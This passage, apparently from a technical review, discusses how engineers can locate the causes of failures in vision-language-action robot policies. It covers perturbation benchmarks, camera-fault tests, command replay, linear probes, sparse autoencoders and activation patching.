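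Only three of the 14 actions name a module inside the model. The other 11 concern the choice of scenes, sensor and map data, optimization of the whole model, verification, or deployment, and an analyst could write most of them for a monolithic network too. In one, developers give so much weight to efficient high-speed cruising that the model merges less safely at ramps. Such an entry identifies a possible source in the development process, but not a location in the network. It resembles the "safety concern" that Abrecht and colleagues place first in the chain, and it can be enough to justify changing the training objective.

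Kou and colleagues argue that ordinary STPA would have missed most of these actions because it focuses on the car in operation. That seems plausible, but they do not report having a separate team analyze the same function with ordinary STPA. They also did not train or drive a system to check whether any of the causal scenarios occurs. Their requirement for more pictures of debris is based on their judgment that a lack of such pictures is a likely cause.

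### Perception and planning labels for a simulated robot

Simulation can add actual failures to such an analysis. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) had one language model design difficult obstacle layouts for a robot and a second criticize them. The robot has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order. A single policy, learned by trial and error, chooses its movements using a seven-beam distance sensor. A simulator ran each layout 50 times and recorded outcomes such as success, collision and timeout. Depending on the results, the next layout was either a variation on that one or something new.

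In the language model's 512 layouts, the robot failed and collided more often than in either of two sets of 512 random layouts. Crowding may explain part of the difference, because the language model usually chose the maximum allowed, ten obstacles and 20 tiles, while the numbers varied in the random layouts.

Hodge and colleagues then mapped failures to the ISO 21448 chain. They used the standard's term "triggering condition" and called the weakness a "functional gap", and their table lists two such gaps. Dense clusters of obstacles near the start expose a planning gap, in which the robot's path planner oscillates or freezes until time runs out. Blocked tiles that force the robot to reverse expose a perception gap, because the robot has no rear-facing sensor.

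Neither label is based on measuring perception or planning. The simulator measures what the robot did and how each run ended, and the policy has no separate planner that could freeze. To find the triggers, the researchers looked for common themes in the text descriptions of layouts with poor results. The language model generated those descriptions, so "dense cluster" partly describes the intended layout rather than the actual one.

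The numbers for individual layouts also fit the planning label poorly. In one of the two layouts the label is based on, the robot collided 144 times in 50 runs but timed out only twice. In the other, a revised version with fewer obstacles near the start, collisions fell to 89 and timeouts rose to 15. If dense clusters made the robot freeze, one would expect thinning them out to reduce the timeouts. Another of the three layouts with the worst rewards was described as having fewer obstacles near the center, where the robot starts.

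A perception failure could produce the same timeouts. The robot has only seven beams, so a gap between two obstacles may fall between beams, and a robot that can't detect the way out would wander until time runs out, however well it chose its movements. The perception label has somewhat better support because the robot is known to lack a rear sensor, but Hodge and colleagues did not rerun the blocked layouts with one to see whether the collisions stopped.

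They did not keep the simulator's replay logs because they were too large, but plan to collect them in future work to investigate what went wrong and why. The logs would contain the robot's movements and the state of the room, and could show whether the robot really swung back and forth before a timeout. The logs alone would not distinguish a robot that failed to detect the gap from one that detected it and turned away.

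The table is still useful as a list of candidates. Each entry links a kind of scene to unsafe behavior, and a developer can add such scenes to the training without deciding whether perception or planning is at fault. But a developer choosing between a better sensor and a different training objective needs to know which candidate was active in the failed runs. They could start by turning the same cluster slightly, so that a beam passes through the gap, and seeing whether the robot gets out.

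## Tests that change the inputs or check the commands

Rotating the obstacle cluster and running the simulated robot again would be a single-factor test. The experimenter keeps the task, starting positions and random seed the same, changes one input to the policy, and compares success rates over many rollouts. The test doesn't require access to the network's internals, so it also works when the developer keeps the policy's weights secret.

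Such a test can rule out explanations that predict the wrong result. If a gripper misses because the network repeats one memorized movement, moving the bowl should not change the movement. If the movement follows the bowl, that explanation is wrong, at least for these scenes. But the test covers the whole path from picture to command, so it can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same movements. Results also vary by chance. A policy that succeeds in 40 of 50 rollouts has a measured success rate of 80%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 11 points.

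In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies on 40 LIBERO tasks with 22 kinds of change, each at three strengths. They paired every altered rollout with an unaltered one that had the same task and starting state, for 93,800 rollouts in total. The changes lowered success rates from 79–97% to 40–63%.

Chen and colleagues sort the changes by what they alter: the camera image, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own position (*proprioception*), the commands on their way to the arm, or the scene. The network doesn't necessarily fail at the point where the change was made. For example, pi-0.5 kept 67% of its normal success rate under mild motion blur and 0.5% under strong blur. The blur may have ruined the network's estimate of where the object was, or the estimate may have stayed accurate while the later layers produced a bad motion because the activations were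 unlike those in training.

### Moved objects and new instructions

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven factors one at a time. Without any changes, OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous commands in chunks, succeeded in 97.1% of rollouts. Its success rate fell to 92.4% with a new background, 59.7% with the main camera moved, and 37.2% with the arm starting in a different pose. Newer models do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all the changes for its own model, 2.1 points above pi-0.5.

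Fei and colleagues attributed typical misses after a camera change to inaccurate localization of the target, and misses after a new starting pose to path planning. They based both labels on watching rollouts from outside, as Hodge and colleagues did when they assigned a "planning gap" to their simulated robot.

Moving the object a long way is more informative, because it shows which way the arm misses. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the arm kept reaching for where the object had usually been in training. The success rates of OpenVLA and of pi-0, the predecessor of pi-0.5, fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, while pi-0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4. When the experimenters removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm grasped at the air where the bottle normally stood.

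These reaches toward the object's old position rule out a slip of the fingers as the cause, since a slip would leave the gripper close to the new position. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that the policy does not locate objects while it runs. This is possible, but a network that computes the new position and makes the familiar movement anyway would also reach for the old one.

Tests of the instruction have the same structure. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran LIBERO with the instruction removed, and pi-0.5 still succeeded in 51.7% of rollouts, down from 96.9%. On many tasks, the scene is enough to identify what to do. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions came within about three points of one trained with them on the 24 household tasks. But pi-0.5 does use language in LIBERO's Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene and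 removing the instruction cut its success rate from 98.0% to 10.2%.

Studies disagree on which tasks suffer without the instruction. Fei and colleagues also blanked it and saw a serious loss for OpenVLA-OFT only on long tasks, whereas Fang and colleagues measured 85.0% success on long tasks and 10.0% on the Goal suite. The two groups may have blanked the instruction differently.

Replacing the instruction with another feasible one tests whether language can override the behavior that the scene prompts. Fang and colleagues did this in familiar LIBERO scenes and scored separately whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction and whether the robot completed the new task. Over four sets of such tasks, pi-0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of rollouts and completed the new task in 13.2%. In 60.9%, it completed the old training task instead.

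Scoring contact separately from task completion gives a rough split of the failures. On tasks that named objects from the background of the bowl scenes, pi-0 touched the right object in 70.9% of rollouts but finished the task in only 34.4%. So in about half the rollouts where it touched the right object, it failed later, in grasping, carrying or placing. Choosing the wrong object can't explain those failures, unless the contact was accidental.

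Fang and colleagues then removed the object used in the original training task from these scenes and repeated the instructions. Averaged over three models, contact with the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and task completion rose from 20% to 40%. In the rollouts that succeeded only after this change, the policy could evidently interpret the instruction and perform the movement well enough, so the earlier failures more likely came from competition with the familiar task. However, removing the object also left less clutter on the table, which may itself have made the named object easier to reach.

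*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) kept the layout fixed and changed one part of the instruction at a time. The success rate of pi-0.5 fell from 93.8% on the original tasks to 21.4% on the new ones. The model succeeded 29.3% of the time when the instruction named a different object to pick up, and failed in all 260 rollouts when it named a different place to put the object down. Hou and Zhao conclude that the model almost completely ignores descriptions of the target location.

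The zero success rate fits that conclusion, but it also fits a policy that registers the new location and has never learned to move to it from this layout. Success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) also saw policies reach for the original object on real robots, and they paired the test with readings of the network's activations.

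### Blank and frozen camera images

Success rates can also hide a difference that matters for safety. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated two camera faults on pi-0.5 and GR00T. The policy receives a black image in a blackout, while in a freeze it keeps receiving the image from the moment the fault began. They trained each model with and without proprioception and ran 150 rollouts per condition on the black bowl tasks.

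GR00T without proprioception never succeeded when the wrist camera failed at the start, whichever fault it was. What the arm did was very different:

| Wrist camera of GR00T, no proprioception | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that succeeded | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rollouts in which a joint exceeded its speed limit | 18.0% | 90.0% |
| Rollouts with a contact force above 100 newtons for at least five control steps | 0.0% | 33.3% |

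The commands may explain this result. With a frozen wrist image, the direction of movement matched that of normal runs almost perfectly during the first second, but had practically no relation to it between 2.5 and 4 seconds. This is plausibly because the frozen image still shows the gripper short of the bowl, so the network keeps commanding an approach that the arm has already made. With a black image, the commanded movements were smaller on average.

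A camera that goes dark or stops updating has malfunctioned, so it falls under functional safety (ISO 26262) and is not a triggering condition in the sense of ISO 21448. A worker's hand over the lens can produce the same black image without a fault, and that would be a condition of the scene. In either case, the test shows what the policy depends on. When Suh and colleagues hid only the objects, and only from the wrist camera, policies without proprioception succeeded in at most 2.7% of rollouts, although the other camera still showed everything on the table. When the objects were hidden from the other camera instead, the policies succeeded in 36.0% to 57.3% of rollouts.

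They also tried pi-0.5 with proprioception on a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl. The policy succeeded in all ten normal trials, in nine with the scene camera black, in five with it frozen, and in none with either wrist-camera fault. With ten trials each, the difference between nine and five could be due to chance. In two of the nine successes with the scene camera black, the robot touched something other than its target, which a success rate would not show.

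One weakness of using black images to test how much a policy depends on its cameras is that they are unfamiliar as well as uninformative. Suh and colleagues replaced the vectors that pi-0.5 computes from a black scene image with averages over ordinary training images. Success rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, even though the averages contain nothing about the current scene, so much of the original loss must have come from the black image being unfamiliar and not from missing information. When Fei and colleagues blackened all cameras, success fell nearly to zero. That rules out a policy that plays back a movement regardless of its input, but for the same reason it doesn't measure how much the policy normally relies on the images. An empty instruction may be just as unfamiliar to a policy as a black image.

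### Bad commands and bad execution

All these tests assume that the arm does what the policy commands. Chen and colleagues dropped that assumption by delaying commands to the simulated arm. With a delay of five control steps, the seven policies kept only 15.7% to 44.5% of their normal success rates, even though their networks were unchanged. On a real robot with a slow data link, an engineer who saw only the failed tasks might start retraining an adequate policy.

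The most direct check compares the logged commands with the motion that followed. Suppose again that the rim of the bowl is at 50 centimeters and the gripper closes at 47. Replaying a command sequence from an earlier successful run, with the bowl in exactly the same place, gives a second check that leaves the policy out entirely. In the following invented cases, the arm was sound when the engineers recorded that earlier run:

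| Commanded closing point | Joint sensors | Tape measure | Replay of the good run | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 cm | 47 cm | 47 cm | Catches the rim | The policy's command |
| 50 cm | 47 cm | 47 cm | Misses | The arm stops short |
| 50 cm | 50 cm | 47 cm | Misses | The joint sensors have drifted |

OpenVLA's logged commands are small displacements of the hand, so the engineer has to add them up to find where the policy commanded the gripper to close. Many arm controllers yield a little on purpose and trail behind their commands even in good runs, so the lag should be compared with the lag in successful runs. The policy also receives new pictures as the arm moves. If the arm stops at 47 centimeters and the next picture shows the gripper short of the rim, a good policy would command another three centimeters. If the policy closes the gripper instead, both it and the worn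 gear contributed to the miss. If the whole approach was a single chunk, no new picture arrived in time for the policy to correct the error.

Fei and colleagues used replay to produce training data. They executed LIBERO's recorded commands in simulated scenes with new lighting, camera angles, backgrounds or additional objects, and kept only the successful runs, more than 20,000 out of 22,400 trajectories. If a replay succeeds in a scene where a policy fails, the simulated arm can do the task and the policy's commands are at fault. Because replay can also succeed against a new background without using camera images, a policy's robustness to backgrounds is not evidence that it looks at the right object. Fei and colleagues left displaced target objects out of this data set because they did not consider automatically generated trajectories reliable enough.

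A person can also drive the robot by sending the same kind of commands as the policy through the same interface. If the person completes the task, the arm, gripper and command format permit it. If they do so while watching only the policy's camera images, the images also contain enough information. Restricting the person to those images distinguishes a poor camera position from a poor network. The test reveals little about accuracy, because a person who sees the gripper stop short will push it further.

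Hou and Zhao did something similar in simulation, with a script in place of the person. For 16 of their new tasks, the script moved the hand from waypoint to waypoint to produce about 150 demonstrations per task, which they used to train pi-0.5. So the simulated arm could perform these tasks with the type of commands that pi-0.5 outputs. But the script knew its waypoints and didn't need the camera, so its success doesn't show whether the images contain enough information for the tasks.

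Suh and colleagues logged commands together with joint speeds and contacts, which is most of what the first check requires. They used the logs to compare faulty cameras with working ones. In all three studies, the data that could help separate policy errors from execution errors were collected for other purposes.

### Changing two inputs at once

Fei and colleagues also combined changes in pairs. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 71.75% of rollouts with a changed object layout, 57.30% with a moved camera, and 35.95% with both. Whether the combination is worse than one should expect depends on the expectation. Taking 97.1% as the undisturbed rate, each change alone leaves a certain fraction of the successes, and multiplying the fractions predicts

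$$97.1 \times \frac{71.75}{97.1} \times \frac{57.30}{97.1} \approx 42.3\%$$

for both together. Adding up the two losses instead predicts

$$97.1 - (97.1 - 71.75) - (97.1 - 57.30) \approx 32.0\%$$

The observed 35.95% lies between the two predictions. Fei and colleagues use a measure that is negative whenever the result is below the multiplied prediction. From negative values across the pairs, they conclude that the changes are entangled in the network's learned representations, but the experiment did not examine any representations. Under the additive prediction, the combined harm from the camera and layout changes would count as slightly less than the sum of their separate harms.

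Even an unmistakable interaction leaves the location open. Suppose engineers place the rim of the bowl at its usual 50 centimeters or at 56, and leave the camera alone or turn it by ten degrees. The fingers catch the rim if they close within two centimeters of it. These are invented successes out of 100 rollouts:

| | Camera in its usual position | Camera turned |
|---|---|---|
| Rim at 50 cm | 96 | 93 |
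| Rim at 56 cm | 94 | 5 |

Either single-factor test alone would have suggested a robust policy. The four cells together eliminate two simple explanations but leave two others:

| Explanation | Neither moved | Bowl moved | Camera turned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network always reaches to 50 cm | Catch | Miss | Catch | Miss |
| The network reads every picture as if the camera had not turned, and is 4 cm off | Catch | Catch | Miss | Miss |
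| With an unfamiliar view, the estimate reverts to 50 cm and the motion follows it | Catch | Catch | Catch | Miss |
| The estimate is always right, but with an unfamiliar view the action expert makes the usual reach to 50 cm | Catch | Catch | Catch | Miss |

The last two explanations call for different retraining. The logged commands don't help to choose between them, because in both cases the gripper goes to 50 centimeters and the arm executes the command faithfully. Adding cells to the table wouldn't help either, as long as both faults produce the same command for every input. The explanations differ in whether the activations contain the number 56 when the gripper closes at 50.

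## Reading what the network represents

To find out whether the activations contain the number 56, an engineer can fit a small reader to them, usually a *linear probe*. The engineer runs the policy in a simulator with the bowl at many distances and records the activation $h$ of one layer at every step, along with the bowl's true distance. A fitting program then finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ for which

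$$\hat{p} = w^\top h + b$$

comes closest to the true distance on average. The policy itself doesn't change. If $\hat{p}$ is also close to the truth in new runs, the distance is *linearly decodable* from that layer. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the gripper holds the bowl, the probe passes the same sum through a sigmoid function, which turns it into a probability.

In the runs with the bowl moved and the camera turned, a probe reading of 56 would suggest that the problem is in the action expert, and a reading of 50 would suggest that it is in the estimate. Both conclusions assume that the probe measures what the network computed, but a probe can also score well for other reasons.

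### Probing OpenVLA for facts about the scene

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to OpenVLA using 50 successful rollouts of the black bowl tasks, five per task. A program labeled every frame with object facts, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and action facts, such as whether the gripper holds the bowl or should move toward the plate. The researchers probed the language model at 33 levels, from its input to its last layer. They expected object facts to be readable in the earlier layers and action facts in the later ones, which would have looked like perception followed by planning.

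Accuracy was above 90% for both kinds of facts at most levels, and only the input level was clearly worse. The expected order did not appear. Lu and colleagues suspect their data is the reason. Every object except the two bowls stood in the same place in all ten tasks, and the robot always carried a bowl to the plate, which made the facts easy to predict and may have hidden a difference between the layers.

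The accuracy figure is also hard to judge on its own. Lu and colleagues dropped facts that held in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but they did not balance the rest. If a fact holds in 5% of frames, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 95% of the time. Every rollout also succeeded, so the data contain no run in which the policy might have perceived the bowl correctly and still missed it.

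### Controls for a probe

A probe may score well by identifying a familiar situation and giving a memorized answer. In the data from the black bowl tasks, a probe that can identify which of the ten tasks is running can predict where most objects are without reading any position. A *control task* measures this effect. Researchers toss a coin for each of the ten tasks, label all its frames 0 or 1, and fit the same kind of probe to these labels. The network can't have learned the coin tosses, so the probe's score on new rollouts of the same tasks shows how well it can do by identifying the task and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang, who proposed control tasks for language models in 2019, call the gap between the real score and the control score *selectivity*. A real score of 95% is weak evidence that the network represents position if the control score is 93%. Testing the probe on tasks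 or bowl positions absent from its training data also makes memorized answers less useful.

A probe may also compute the distance itself from activations that only pass the image along. Researchers can check this by fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the network. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) ran this check for pi-0.5 on a real robot, and the probe fitted to the untrained action expert performed at chance.

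Another check is to fit the probe to the network's raw input. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) compared such probes with probes on activations from four layers, using 400 LIBERO episodes. The probes predicted how the average of the camera image's input vectors would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. The score was $R^2$, which is 0 for always guessing the average change and 1 for a perfect prediction. On the black bowl tasks, the best probe reached 0.14 for one step and 0.62 for 30 steps.

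Probes given activations beat those given only raw input at every horizon in all four suites. At 10 and 30 steps, the best probes received both, so the comparison there shows that adding activations to the input improves predictions. All 123 probes with an $R^2$ above zero passed a test with shuffled labels. The middle layers gave the best predictions. The advantage over raw input was smaller in versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO.

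Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains an implicit *world model*, meaning that it represents how its surroundings will change. The results also fit a simpler explanation, because the activations presumably encode the movement that the policy is about to command, and the arm's movement causes much of the change in the image. A probe could also detect the stage of a familiar task, which largely determines the next 30 steps. Separating these explanations would require rollouts in which the same command has different effects, for example because the bowl is glued to the table in some of them. Averaging over the image also prevents the probes from showing which object the network predicts will move, as Molinari and colleagues acknowledge.

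A probe that passes all these checks can still measure the wrong quantity if that quantity is correlated with the intended one. In successful runs, the gripper closes where the rim is, so a probe fitted to the last frames before the grasp may have learned to read the gripper's position instead of the bowl's. When the gripper closes at 47 centimeters and misses a rim at 50, this probe will output 47, and the engineer will wrongly blame perception. The remedy is to fit the probe to runs in which the two positions differ, such as failed grasps and runs in which someone moved the bowl at the last moment.

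### "Encoded but Not in Control"

Jiang and colleagues used probes to investigate policies that pick up the wrong object. Each of the ten scenes in LIBERO's Object suite contains the object named in the original instruction and five others, all visible and within reach. The researchers kept the scene and the robot's starting pose fixed and changed only the object named in the instruction, for example from ketchup to milk. They tested pi-0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two *world-action models*, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict future camera images. They then repeated the test with pi-0.5 and GR00T in six real scenes.

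| Share of trials | Went for requested object | Completed requested task | Went for original object | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| pi-0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
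| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Poor motor skill can't explain these failures, because the arm usually completed the original task, which the instruction no longer asked for.

For the probes, Jiang and colleagues ran pi-0.5 and GR00T once on each of the 60 combinations of scene and requested object, and on 36 combinations from the real scenes. They averaged each layer's activations over the positions of the instruction's words. On held-out combinations, the probes identified the requested object with essentially perfect accuracy before and after fine-tuning on the robot tasks.

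This result is less surprising than it sounds, because one of the averaged positions started as the word "milk". Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the word's identity can easily survive to the last layer. A probe on the raw word vectors would probably succeed too. Jiang and colleagues claim only that the network did not completely lose the identity of the requested object, and they note that the probes don't show whether the network connected the word to the right object in the image. Probing for the requested object's position would test that better, provided the probe had to find the milk carton's position in runs where the arm went for the ketchup.

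Probes for the scene, fitted to the same word positions, were also nearly perfectly accurate. This result is more informative because each object name occurs in six of the ten simulated scenes, so someone who knew only the instruction could guess the scene correctly just one time in six. Attention must therefore have brought information about the image to the word positions. Jiang and colleagues mention the need for probe controls but don't report a control task.

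#### The action lens

A probe is a new reader that somebody has to fit. The *layerwise action lens* instead reuses the policy's own output stage, which normally converts only the last layer's activations into a movement. Jiang and colleagues applied it to every layer of the part that generates the motion. In all four models, this part refines random numbers into a movement over several passes. At pass $s$ and layer $l$, the lens gives the movement

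$$\hat{A}^{(s,l)} = X^{(s)} + \Delta_s \, R_s\big(h^{(s,l)}\big)$$

where $X^{(s)}$ is the unfinished movement at the start of the pass, $R_s$ is the output stage, and $\Delta_s$ is the size of the refinement step. Jiang and colleagues took one successful rollout per model and recomputed every chunk with altered instructions, keeping the images and the initial random numbers the same and leaving the arm still. They then measured how far each altered instruction moved the result:

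$$D^{(s,l)} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(\hat{A}^{(s,l)}_{\text{new},k} - \hat{A}^{(s,l)}_{\text{original},k}\big)^2$$

The sum runs over all $n$ numbers in the chunk, which for pi-0.5 is ten commands of seven numbers each. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene generally changed the movement least, naming another visible object changed it more, and using a random sentence changed it most. So the instruction affects the motion while the network is computing it.

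However, $D$ measures the size of a change and not its direction, so a two-centimeter shift toward the milk counts the same as one away from it. The differences generally grew in later passes, but part of that growth could be carried over from earlier passes, since each pass starts from a movement that the altered instruction has already changed. The intermediate movements are also only rough indications, because training prepares the output stage to read only the last layer. In the bowl example, an engineer could use the lens to check whether the intermediate movement ends at 56 or 50 centimeters, and at which layer it switches between them.

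#### Attention shares and scene identity

Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each group of positions contributes to the motion through attention. For each position $i$ in the action expert, they added up the vectors that attention brings to it from position $j$, over all layers, to get $e_{ij}$. The share of position $j$ is the length of that vector relative to the total:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\|e_{ij}\|}{\sum_{j'} \|e_{ij'}\|}$$

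On LIBERO, the instruction's words had a share of 25.6% to 27.9% in pi-0.5 and 18.5% to 23.4% in GR00T. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, their share was about 1.7% in pi-0.5 and about 12% in GR00T. In the real scenes, it was 9.7% in pi-0.5 and 13.5% in GR00T. Images or the robot's own state had larger shares.

Other results from Jiang and colleagues suggest that the instruction's share is a poor measure of its influence, although they describe its contribution as weak. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered pi-0.5's success rate from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO's Object suite, and from 72.8% to 48.9% on RoboTwin without visual changes. Both rates fell by about a third, although the instruction's share was roughly 15 times as large on LIBERO. A short vector can change the motion a lot if it points in the right direction, so a small share does not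 rule out a large effect. Information from the instruction may also move to image positions inside the backbone, where the measure counts it as visual.

They show another mismatch with one example from pi-0.5. After they changed the requested object from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, attention from the object's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which the arm then grasped.

Finally, they examined how fine-tuning changed the activations at the word positions. They split the activations of pi-0.5 and GR00T into 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation depends on the scene and how much on the requested object. The part due to the scene alone is

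$$U_{\text{scene}} = R^2_{\text{scene and object}} - R^2_{\text{object}}$$

where each $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the named factors explain. If scene and object together explain 70% of a component and the object alone explains 20%, the scene contributes 50% of its own. The object's own part, $U_{\text{object}}$, follows in the same way. After fine-tuning, $U_{\text{scene}}$ was higher and $U_{\text{object}}$ lower for all 12 components, in every layer they analyzed from the second onward.

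This shift can coexist with perfect probe accuracy. Even if the requested object accounts for only 5% of the variation, a probe can separate the objects without error as long as nothing else varies along the directions that carry that 5%. The shift is consistent with a policy that chooses its target by the scene, but Jiang and colleagues state that their findings do not establish a causal mechanism for the failure. They identify *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) as the closest precedent for *Encoded but Not in Control*. It also reports that information about the prompt was decodable in pi-0.5 while the behavior depended on it only weakly.

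### Features found without labels

A probe can only find quantities that somebody thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, looks for recurring patterns without labels. It approximates an activation $x$ as a sum of learned directions $u_i$,

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(x)\, u_i$$

where an encoder computes the coefficients $\alpha_i(x) \ge 0$ from the activation. In the basic version, training minimizes

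$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer coefficients active. Each direction with its coefficient is a *feature*. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers check what the moments when its coefficient is largest have in common, such as a gripper closing on an object.

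In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on pi-0.5 and OpenVLA. They kept a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each activation and set the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. In pi-0.5's backbone, they kept 100 of 2,048 coefficients.

Swann and colleagues then sorted the features into general and memorized ones. A general feature responds to the same kind of event in many different episodes. For example, a grasping feature might switch on briefly whenever the gripper closes on something. A memorized feature responds to a particular sequence in a few demonstrations and often stays on for much of the episode. They measured how many episodes each feature appears in, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strong it gets. They then labeled a random sample by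 hand and trained a classifier on these measurements to sort the rest.

The large majority of the features were memorized. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 for OpenVLA. Fine-tuning on small robot data sets increased memorization. Features were more general after training on DROID, a large and varied collection of robot demonstrations, or with *knowledge insulation*, which protects the backbone from damage during fine-tuning.

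Memorized features would help explain why an arm reaches for a salad dressing bottle that is no longer there. But the SAE may exaggerate the memorization. It is trained to reconstruct its input accurately, and in a small data set, a direction that captures one scene's background can reduce the error in every frame of that scene. A feature for an object that appears in only a few demonstrations may also look memorized, even if it would respond to the same object anywhere. Ahmed and colleagues dispute the finding because Swann and colleagues averaged all positions in a frame before fitting the SAE. Ahmed and colleagues instead fitted SAEs to each position separately and report many general features.

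*Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four measurements to compare VLAs with world-action models, arguing that probes alone don't provide a common set of features for such comparisons. Memorized features are hard to use for locating a failure, though, because a feature that responds to one demonstration as a whole combines the scene, the instruction and the movement. An engineer may find that the feature from a demonstration with the rim at 50 centimeters was active when the gripper missed the rim at 56. That would suggest the policy treated the new scene as the old one, but it wouldn't show whether the mistake arose in estimating the position or in choosing the movement.

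### A reading of 50 or 56 centimeters

Suppose a distance probe reads 50 in the 95 failed runs where the camera was turned and the rim was at 56. For a SOTIF analyst, this is only weak evidence of a perception insufficiency, because the network may still encode the distance differently when the camera is turned, at positions the engineer did not probe, or in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

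The engineer can check the probe on the five successful runs under the same conditions. The gripper reached 56 centimeters in those runs, so the network very probably represented the distance in some form. If the probe reads 50 there too, it can't detect the distance in this view, and its readings from the failed runs are useless. Runs with the turned camera and the rim at 50 can't replace this check, because a probe that always reads 50 would pass. Five runs are few, so the engineer should collect more.

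To see how weak the evidence can be, assume that a perception failure and a later failure are equally likely at first. Assume also that the probe misses the true distance in 90% of perception failures and in 45% of later failures. A missed distance then raises the probability of a perception failure from 50% to

$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.45} \approx 67\%$$

An analyst who orders more training images of bowls on this basis would treat the wrong problem in one case out of three. If the analyst first improves the probe until it misses the distance in only 5% of later failures, the same result raises the probability that the diagnosis is correct to about 95%.

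A reading of 56 makes a failure to extract the distance from the image less likely, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the later computation, because the action expert may ignore the distance or mishandle it. The fault could also still be in the backbone, since attention may have copied a wrong distance to the instruction's last word, and the action expert may read it there. The engineer can find where the two values diverge by probing the image positions and the last word layer by layer. But a 50 at the last word is harmless if the action expert gets the distance from somewhere else. To find out, the engineer has to overwrite the 50 with 56 and see where the gripper closes.

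## Intervening on the network's internal computation

Overwriting the 50 with a 56 is an example of *activation patching*. For the bowl, it takes three passes through the network:

1. The engineer runs the policy on a case that works, with the rim at 56 centimeters and the camera in its usual position, and saves the activations. This is the clean run.
2. The engineer runs it on the case that fails, with the rim still at 56 but the camera turned. In this corrupted run, the policy commands the gripper to close at 50.
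3. The engineer repeats the failing case but replaces one activation, say at the instruction's last word in layer 12, with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The effect of the patch at layer $\ell$ is the change in some measure $\mathcal{M}$ of the output, such as the distance by which the gripper misses:

$$E_\ell = \mathcal{M}_{\text{with patch}} - \mathcal{M}_{\text{without patch}}$$

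If the commanded closing point moves from 50 to 56, the miss shrinks from six centimeters to zero and the effect is −6. Repeating the third pass for other layers and positions shows where a correction helps.

The saved activation may carry more than the distance. It comes from a run with a familiar camera view, so the patch may have worked only because it removed the signs of an unfamiliar view. The engineer can check this with an interchange intervention, using the activation from a different clean run, in which the rim was at 53. If the patch transfers the distance, the gripper should close at 53, where there is no rim. If it only removes the signs of the unfamiliar view, the gripper should still close at 56.

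### Restoring a missing instruction

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang used this kind of patch to find where pi-0.5 reads its goal. The experiment is part of a study with over 420,000 rollouts of five VLAs and ACT, a small policy without language input. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words in scenes that allowed several tasks, then edited the backbone's activations at the positions of those words:

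| Instruction and edit | Rollouts of pi-0.5 that completed the chosen task |
|---|---|
| True instruction, no edit | 139 of 150 |
| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 |
| Filler, activations replaced with averages from runs with the true instruction | 137 of 150 |
| Filler, one direction for the chosen task added | 113 of 150 |
| Filler, random direction of the same length added | 6 of 150 |
| Filler, direction for a different task added | 2 of 150 |

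The controls make this result convincing, because an edit of the same size had no such benefit unless it carried the right task. The single direction worked at layer 2, but a pilot experiment at layers 9 and 13 had found no effect, so the rest of the network apparently reads the instruction early.

Results depended on the type of edit and the model. Replacing the activations restored the task in 44 of 50 rollouts of SmolVLA, but adding a single direction never did. In OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert, a correction at each position raised the number of successes only from six to eight out of 30. The edits also came from runs of the same task in the same scene. They restored a goal the policy could already pursue, and the experiment did not test whether an edit can override a competing instruction.

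### Attribution patching

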